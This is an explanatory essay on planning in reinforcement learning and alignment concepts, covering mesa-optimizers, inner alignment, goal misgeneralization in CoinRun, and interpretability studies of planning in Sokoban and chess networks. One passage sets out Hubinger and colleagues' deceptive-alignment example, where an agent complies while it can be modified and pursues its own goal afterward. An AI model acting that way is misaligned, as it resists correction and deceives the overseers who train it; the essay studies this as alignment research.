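TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, trains a policy and also plans before acting. Its planner samples short sequences of actions, including some that the policy suggests, and runs them through a learned model. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus a learned value for the last state. This resembles PlaNet's search with a value function added, a combination that the comparison of PlaNet and Dreamer did not include.

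Such an agent still searches before every action, including those where its policy would have been good enough. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a further policy to decide when a search is worth the time. At each decision, this policy chooses between a fast network, which acts immediately, and a planner, which can look ahead by various numbers of steps. A plan of k steps takes k units of time to carry out and another αk to compute, where α is the computing time per planned step. With α = 0.5, a planned route of 10 steps takes 15 units. The fast network would take 10 units if it followed the same route, but 30 if it took a 30-step route instead.

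The deciding policy takes as input the fast network's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and its own recent choices. Labiosa and Hanna measure the uncertainty with several copies of the fast network, for example by how much their proposed movements differ. The policy isn't given direct observations of the environment, because it could then fail in unfamiliar places for the same reason as the fast network.

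They tested the method in five environments where the agent has to reach a goal, usually with 20 tasks, half of which the fast network had trained on. The combined agent reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted. When they also trained the fast network on the planner's solutions, the agent planned less and less.

Their fast network learned by imitation, not from simulated experience, so the experiment doesn't compare decision-time planning with background planning. It also assumes a planner that reliably finds near-optimal actions, which leaves out the model errors that determined much of the outcome in Alver and Precup's comparison. But it does penalize the planner for the time it takes.

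## Learned optimizers and the vocabulary of alignment research

Labiosa and Hanna trained their agent to decide when to plan, but they gave it a ready-made planner. The designers of Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer also wrote the planning procedures themselves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered whether training could produce a planner inside a neural network without anyone intending it. They work in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want, and they worried that such a planner might pursue some other goal.

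### Optimizers that training produces

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms are optimizers, and so is gradient descent, which searches through possible weights for a neural network. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Under this definition, two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, called the definition "very mechanistic" on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021.

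The training procedure is the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer one level below ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers choose the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network's own search maximizes.

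Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. Searching for doors and searching for red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so the reward doesn't favor either one. If the agent learned to search for red things, then in mazes with blue doors and red objects it will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the agent's learned objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

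"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrated the idea with TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose network contains a tree search. Its designers built in the search, but a plain Q-learning agent with a flexible enough network might learn a similar one. The paper acknowledged that this was speculation and expressed the view that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Training or run time

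"Risks from Learned Optimization" begins its argument for expecting mesa-optimizers by measuring optimization in bits. One bit halves the number of candidate policies, so singling out one policy among 1,024 takes 10 bits. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from the base optimizer during training or from the network's own search at run time.

Suppose an environment consists of N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own in each situation costs f(x) of them, and the rest goes into tuning the network's responses in advance, spread over all N situations. The optimization applied to each situation is then

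(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this as large as possible. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. With P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², chosen here only for illustration, the best divisions are:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Advance tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no run-time search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
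| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, searching at run time adds almost nothing. With 1,000, the base optimizer does best to spend everything on building the searcher.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Neural networks often generalise, so the most doubtful assumption is that tuning for one situation never helps in another. Search helped MuZero far more in Go than in Atari, so the argument's strength probably varies a lot between tasks.

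In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues expected training to be more likely to produce a system that searches on some tasks than on others. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training does not need to produce a searcher for it. In chess, Go and shogi, the best programs they knew of used a tree search written by programmers. They thought that a plain Q-learning agent that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search too.

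A base optimizer that favours short descriptions may also favour search. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training might produce a general maze solver even if the agent only ever sees one maze. Penalizing slow computation instead encourages working out heuristics in advance. A table that stores a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

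Even a mesa-optimizer may rely on computation done in advance. Hubinger and colleagues compared evolution to a base optimizer that selects for reproduction, and humans to mesa-optimizers that care about food, friends and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain itself makes this computation unnecessary, but people can then pursue what they care about at the expense of reproduction, for instance by choosing not to have children.

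A short search in the three-state example goes wrong in a similar way when it relies on the outdated value for B, but that value is an estimate of future reward, so experience can correct it. A mesa-objective isn't an estimate of anything, so the network has no basis of its own for correcting it.

### The two vocabularies compared

*Risks from Learned Optimization* does not use the terms "decision-time" or "background planning", although Sutton and Barto's second edition had appeared the year before. Its 35 references include papers on AlphaZero and TreeQN, but neither the textbook nor any work on Dyna. Hubinger and colleagues wrote of optimization "at runtime" where Sutton and Barto might have written of planning at decision time, and they called work done beforehand "pre-computation".

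Run-time search is close to decision-time planning and has the same advantage. A mesa-optimizer only has to find a good action for the current case, while the base optimizer has to find heuristics that work in every case. But an optimizer in Hubinger's sense needs only a set of candidates and an objective for scoring them, and decision-time planning requires a model.

Ordinary training resembles background planning because both leave the agent with responses it can use without further search. Q-learning from real experience is a base optimizer, but it is not planning in Sutton and Barto's sense because it uses no model of the environment. Dreamer's training does use a model, so it is background planning.

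Hubinger and colleagues mostly assumed that training ends and leaves a fixed network, which then acts. Sutton and Barto's division between background and decision-time planning doesn't match this split between training and acting, since Dyna does background planning at run time and MuZero does decision-time planning during training.

Applying both sets of terms to the same systems gives:

| System | In Sutton and Barto's terms | In Hubinger and colleagues' terms |
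|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | No planning | A base optimizer produces a table, which is not an optimizer |
| Dyna-Q | Background planning | The same, with simulated updates as part of the base optimizer |
| MuZero choosing a move | Decision-time planning | An optimizer that programmers built in |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Background planning | Part of the base optimizer, although it runs a search |
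| A network that has learned to search with its own model before acting | Decision-time planning | A mesa-optimizer |

The last two rows show what each vocabulary adds. "Mesa-optimizer" indicates that training produced the search, which matters if one is worried about the search's objective. Sutton and Barto's terms leave this out, but they separate Dyna-Q from plain Q-learning, while Hubinger's terms barely distinguish the two.

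### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues first published their work as a series of blog posts. Within days, the alignment researcher Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that their definition covered only half of what people mean by optimization. He called the two halves selection and control.

A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result, is an example. A control process follows a single path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Demski's example was a heat-seeking missile, which might have a simple model of where its target is but still steer by a formula without comparing alternatives, in which case it has no goal under the 2019 definition.

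Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller, because each move in the real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski thought that searching inside the controller was the best known way to build a powerful one. He also described using search to design a controller, for example by training a robot's neural network in a physics simulation. The chess program does decision-time planning, and the robot's training is background planning if the simulation counts as the robot's model.

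So his distinction doesn't correspond to Sutton and Barto's. Background and decision-time planners both select, since they can try actions in the model without real consequences, and both control, since their real actions can't be undone. Only the decision-time planner selects after observing a state and before acting in it.

Demski considered defining selection as offline optimization and control as online optimization. By offline he meant that only the end result matters, as when a network trains for millions of steps before anyone uses it, and by online that every outcome along the way counts. He remarked that reinforcement learning began with the online case in mind, but people now often use it offline to produce an agent. He found this definition the best so far but not quite right, because evolution is clearly a selection process and yet looks more like online optimization. He ended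 by saying he was probably still somewhat confused.

In August 2020, Demski's post *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* applied the distinction to the systems that training produces. A mesa-searcher looks through options inside the network, while a mesa-controller steers towards something without doing so. The post arose from a discussion of recurrent networks trained on many bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. After its weights are frozen, such a network still improves on each new problem by exploring first and then settling on the best option. Hubinger and colleagues had already described this kind of work as the closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

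Some readers objected that any good policy for a bandit problem must take past payoffs into account, much as a policy for the video game Pong must take the ball's position into account, so the improvement is not evidence that the network contains a search. In the related thread *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), one commenter doubted that the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control meant much, since one can solve many problems exactly.

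### Harmful goals without a search

A more serious objection is that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. One example critics used was a small network trained to collect keys and open chests with them. It does no explicit search, but it learns to head for the nearest key even when that doesn't earn reward.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstrations of what they called goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They had used a model-free training method, so the agent had no built-in planner for either background or decision-time planning. The result holds whether or not its network searched internally.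 The agent failed in the same way as the one in the red-door example, but an observer can establish this from its behaviour without knowing which algorithm it runs.

Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection in a footnote, where they wrote that their real worry was optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search was enough to produce coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether it was either necessary or sufficient. One of them, Mikulik, later moved further in this direction. In a forum comment collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommended a post of his own as a complement to the original series, partly because it puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization.

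The best reason for keeping search in the definition is a different kind of failure, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent plays five episodes on a small grid and wants to reach corner B, while training rewards corner A. Its programmers can modify it only after the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, they change its objective and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent must look ahead and know how its training works to see that the second plan is better. Demski similarly wrote that a powerful controller without search might be severely misaligned, "but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns". The search-based definition is therefore too narrow for the CoinRun failure but more useful for deliberate deception.

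People also disagreed about whether search was likely to appear at all. Some argued that complicated tasks would eventually require it. Others pointed out that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, were not designed to search, though they may have learned to, since they had internal memory. Another argument was that search uses more computation than heuristics, so training that rewards efficiency would tend to remove it. This argument now looks weaker in one respect. Since 2024, companies have trained language models such as OpenAI's o-series to work through long chains of intermediate text before answering, and these models improve when they spend more computation on a question. That computation happens at run time, although much of it may not be search in the strict sense.

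### Direct and amortised optimization

The alignment terms closest to Sutton and Barto's come from Beren Millidge, who adapted them from statistics. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and two co-authors, 2020) had already applied them to reinforcement learning. It described model-based planning as an iterative computation for the case at hand, and model-free learning as "amortised" inference, which reuses the results of learning in many later cases. The paper's combined algorithm behaved like a model-based planner early in learning and like a model-free agent once it had enough data.

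*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (Millidge, 2022) brought this distinction into alignment research. A direct optimizer computes a response to each situation as it arises. Millidge's main example is Monte Carlo tree search. An amortised optimizer learns a function from situations to solutions beforehand, then evaluates that function for each decision. If a search takes 1,000 units of compute per decision, and a policy takes 100,000 units to learn and 1 unit per decision to run, the policy uses less compute in total after about 100 decisions.

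Direct optimization means nearly the same thing as decision-time planning in these examples. Amortised optimization is a wider category than background planning because it includes Q-learning from real experience and nearly all supervised learning. Millidge linked the two terms to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, as he had in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), an earlier version of the post. That link does not hold for Dyna and Dreamer, which are model-based but act from stored values or a trained policy, so by Millidge's definitions they are amortised when they act. The term "background planning" describes exactly what these agents do, but neither Millidge's post nor *Selection vs Control* contains it.

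Millidge thought the distinction mattered for safety. Given enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before. An amortised agent relies on its network generalising from its training data, so Millidge expected it to stay closer to its past behaviour and to be much safer overall. He recognised that misgeneralization was the main danger for such agents. The CoinRun agent went wrong after a small change in a level, but its mistake still resembled its past behaviour, roughly as he predicted.

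In these terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether amortised training will produce a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge was fairly uncertain but thought the networks of the time made this difficult. A network that computes its output in a fixed number of steps has little room for the repeated branching of a tree search. He saw more room for search across several forward passes, because a language model can use text it has already written as a scratchpad. Reasoning models now work in roughly this way.

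The names remain unsettled. In May 2026, a commenter linked to *Selection vs Control* under a post titled *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*.

### Mesa-optimization inside a transformer

Machine learning researchers outside this debate have used "mesa-optimization" in a narrower sense. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They trained small transformers on linear regression problems and found that the networks' computations closely matched gradient descent. They called these networks mesa-optimizers, and in 2023 they extended the idea to transformers that predict the next item in a sequence.

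Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict the number that goes with 3. One could assume the rule y = wx, start with w = 0 and repeatedly adjust w to reduce the squared error on the two pairs. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the prediction for 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6. A transformer can carry out steps like these in successive layers.

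This resembles the 2019 definition, since training has produced a network that itself runs an optimization. Millidge mentioned linear regression as a possible early example of a mesa-optimizer within a single pass. But the network searches over prediction rules, not actions, to fit the examples in its input. It has no model of the consequences of its actions, so by Sutton and Barto's definition it isn't planning, either in the background or at decision time. The finding that a network can do gradient descent on two pairs of numbers is therefore weak evidence about whether a trained agent looks ahead before it moves. Researchers have tested that more directly by examining the networks of agents that play Sokoban.

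## Planning inside Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at DeepMind trained an agent to play the game well without giving it a model or a search procedure. Others have since looked inside its network for a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) concluded that the agent does "decision-time planning", though they had to loosen the textbook's definition of the term to apply it to this agent.

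### An agent without a model

The agent comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. To update the numbers for a square, a layer combines its input with the memory of that square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The version that worked best has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

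Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Like DreamerV3's actor, the network learns by a form of Reinforce, but it learns only from real moves, so its learning is model-free.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An agent that simulates moves with an explicit model solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates value iteration solved 56%. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels when given more time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

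Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network extra computation on the same input. The agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the delay.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour, specifically whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. They acknowledged that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, but asked how one should describe a network that imitates such a planner almost perfectly.

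### Bush and colleagues' definition

Bush and colleagues weren't satisfied with behaviour alone, because a large collection of learned heuristics might produce the same results. They looked for planning inside the network, and so they needed a definition that didn't presuppose a separate model. In their account, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
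- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
- The plans influence what it does.

They use "planning" and "decision-time planning" interchangeably, and state that their definition does not aim to cover background planning.

### Reading routes from the memory

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that a planner in Sokoban would keep track of the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either direction can be recorded as "never".

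Suppose the last box is three squares to the left of its target. The box's square and the next two squares to its right should have the label "right" for box pushes, and all the others should have "never". After the first push, the label on the box's original square should change to "never" too.

To find out whether the network holds this information, they used linear probes. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square by fitted weights and picks one of the five labels. It has only 160 weights, so it can't work out a solution itself. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the memory. They scored the probes by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives all five labels equal weight, so a probe can't score well by always answering "never". These are the averages over the five labels:

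| What the probe predicts | From the board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach to a square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Next box push off a square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well roughly doubled the scores from the board, but raised the scores from the memory at layer 2 by only 0.01 to 0.03. The network therefore seems to store the information about a square at that square's position in its memory.

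Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming actions, such as left, left, up. Probes that predicted the actions one to ten steps ahead did only a little better using the network's memory than using the board. The agent appears to store its plan as routes across the grid, without a clear record of which route it will follow first. Their own definition requires a sequence of actions, and the routes determine much of that sequence but not all of it.

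### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues displayed the probes' labels tick by tick, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often for several boxes at once. In classical AI, this is called bidirectional search. MuZero's tree search only works forward from the current state.

The network also changed some of its planned routes. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's own summary of the work, describes a level in which the network first planned to push a box along a corridor, the shortest way to its target. The box would then have blocked the corridor, which the agent needed to use to get below the box and push it up. The network revised this part of its plan before acting on it. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then sent one of them elsewhere.

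These examples are the main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. They are weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions because they show that bad plans disappear, but not which part of the network evaluates them.

The measurements over time are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' scores rose over those ticks. The scores measure how well a plan matches what the agent goes on to do, so they would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But the agent also solves more levels after such a delay. During the first 50 million steps of training, this benefit appeared at about the same stage as the stored routes.

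The network also formed sensible routes in levels unlike those it was trained on, including levels with six boxes, levels with walls that appeared or vanished, and levels with no agent.

### Overwriting the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They did this in 200 levels where the agent had a choice of path and in 200 where a box did, and compared the results with those of random patterns of similar size:

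| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns often had success rates of about 30%, with large variation between them, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the memory along the short route. The probe patterns did much better, particularly in the third layer.

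Another test, on 200 levels, improved the agent's play. In each level, a box next to a target stood at the entrance to a corridor with another box at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target straight away blocked the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels by default, but it solved most of them if it first stood still for a few steps. Adding the right patterns to its memory also let it solve levels that it would otherwise have failed, without extra time. These patterns supplied part of the plan that the network would have needed more ticks to find.

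### Pacing to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied the same kind of agent in parallel. They used harder levels and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward.

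They argued that the loops give the agent time to plan. Most loops began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and plans improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they trained agents that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced many of the loops with waiting.

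Labiosa and Hanna had to train a separate policy to decide when planning was worth the delay. The DRC learned something similar from ordinary reward, because agents got more reward when they paused before a push they couldn't undo.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence of plans but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the extra time the agent needed for a level didn't correlate with the number of positions A* examined.

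### A claimed mesa-optimizer

A year later, the group worked out much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a probe is often unnecessary, because single numbers in the memory already represent moves. For example, one number for a square might be high if a box there will go right. They called each such set of numbers, one per square, a path channel. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

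The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks a first move beside each box and each target.
2. Its connections copy a mark for "right" to the next square on the right, extending the route from the box. Other connections extend it backward from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same connections pass back along the route until a blocked route fades out.
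4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the agent's memory at first, but within two steps one had eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes remained. When they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

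They concluded that this is an agentic mesa-optimizer, an agent trained to run its own optimization, and that it settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence for search is stronger than it was in 2024, since the network now appears to represent competing routes and choose between them. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and the evidence for that is less clear.

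Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to a value function, but those values don't reflect the length of a route, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually picks a short route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take a longer one. They describe this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. It could also be a sign that the network has no explicit objective, only a mechanism that tends to keep good routes. Either way, nobody has shown this agent pursuing a goal that its training didn't reward, which was the original worry about mesa-optimizers.

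### Must a planner have an explicit model?

In reinforcement learning, decision-time planning usually means that an agent consults a model to choose its next action. Hamrick and colleagues used the term in this way, and Bush and colleagues cite them for it. Their own definition keeps the prediction of consequences but drops the requirement for an explicit model. They compared agents by how much of the machinery the designers supplied. Part of their classification looks like this:

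| Agent | Model | Search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given by the rules | Written by programmers |
| MuZero | Learned, as a separate component | Written by programmers |
| Thinker | Learned, as a separate component | Learned |
| DRC | No separate model | No separate procedure |

The stricter definition is easy to apply, because anyone who knows an agent's design can tell whether it has a model. It also identifies a part that researchers can examine or replace. He and colleagues could compare MuZero's predictions with real rewards, and Hamrick and colleagues could replace the model with a simulator. In the three-state example, the agent chose correctly as soon as its model contained the new reward.

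The DRC has no separate place to enter such a change, so by this test it resembles a model-free learner when the reward changes. If one target became worthless but looked the same as before, the agent would presumably keep pushing boxes to it until further training changed its weights. The agent resembles a planner when the layout changes, because a new wall appears in the network's input and the network can plan around it.

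The looser definition makes it possible to look for planning in networks that nobody designed to plan, which is what alignment researchers care about. It is also close to definitions in classical AI and neuroscience, where planning means choosing actions by their expected outcomes. But it is much harder to apply. Making the case for one small network took probes, interventions and a study of individual weights, and whether the agent evaluates its plans is still the least certain of the conditions.

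The two sides may be closer than they look. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond. Bush's summary describes the DRC's memory as an "implicit" model that doesn't capture all of the environment's dynamics. Taufeeque and colleagues found connections that encode where a box ends up after a push and prevent it from passing through walls, and they call these part of a learned transition model. By Sutton and Barto's definition, what the agent learned could count as a model, and using it to choose a move would be planning in the ordinary sense. "Model-free" would then describe only how the agent was trained.

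### Background planning becomes planning "during training"

Bush and colleagues set background planning aside, but they described it as an agent using a world model during training to learn a better policy or value function, citing Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook. Elsewhere they cited Sutton's 1991 Dyna paper as an example of using a model during training.

Dyna doesn't fit this description well, because its agents have no separate training phase. They plan while acting and earning rewards, as in Sutton's blocked-path experiment. The description fits if the agent's whole life counts as training, but then "training" no longer refers to a distinct period. Sutton and Barto's own distinction depends on whether planning focuses on the current state.

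The narrower meaning probably comes from the way people now build agents. Dreamer practises in imagination during training, and its weights stay fixed afterwards, so for Dreamer "background" and "during training" coincide. The DRC's weights also stay fixed after training, so Bush and colleagues' conclusion would be the same under either meaning. The difference matters for an agent that keeps learning after its release, because it may still do background planning then.

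The definition that Zhao took from Alver and Precup, planning that doesn't immediately improve the next decision, doesn't mention training. Dyna fits the definition better, but not perfectly, because one of its randomly chosen updates may change the value the agent needs next.

The DRC itself also blurs the distinction between background and decision-time planning, because some of its planning isn't for the next move and the network keeps the result. While the agent walks towards one box, its network can extend a route for another, and Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that hold such plans for much later. But the plan covers only the current level and leaves the weights unchanged, so "decision-time planning" still describes it better. It resembles a tree search that keeps the useful part of its tree after each move.

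### Look-ahead in chess and language models

Few related studies of other networks use the textbook's terms in their titles or abstracts. Chess papers mostly use the term "look-ahead". *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. The network is a transformer that chooses a move without running a tree search, so a network can evidently do some looking ahead within a fixed number of layers.

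Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to information about positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to see whether look-ahead fails there or works but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A network can therefore meet Bush and colleagues' first condition in a position but fail their third.

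Bush and colleagues treat look-ahead as less than planning. They say Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead but didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan.

A 2024 study of language models by Men and colleagues has "look-ahead planning" in its title. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhymed verse, picks out possible rhyming words before it begins a line, and called this planning. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that such explanations hold only for the prompts studied, while an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

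Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both compare their agents to language models that reason at length before answering, and both call the extra computation "test-time compute". This term is broader than "decision-time planning" because it covers any computation a trained system does on a problem, whether or not the system predicts the consequences of its actions.
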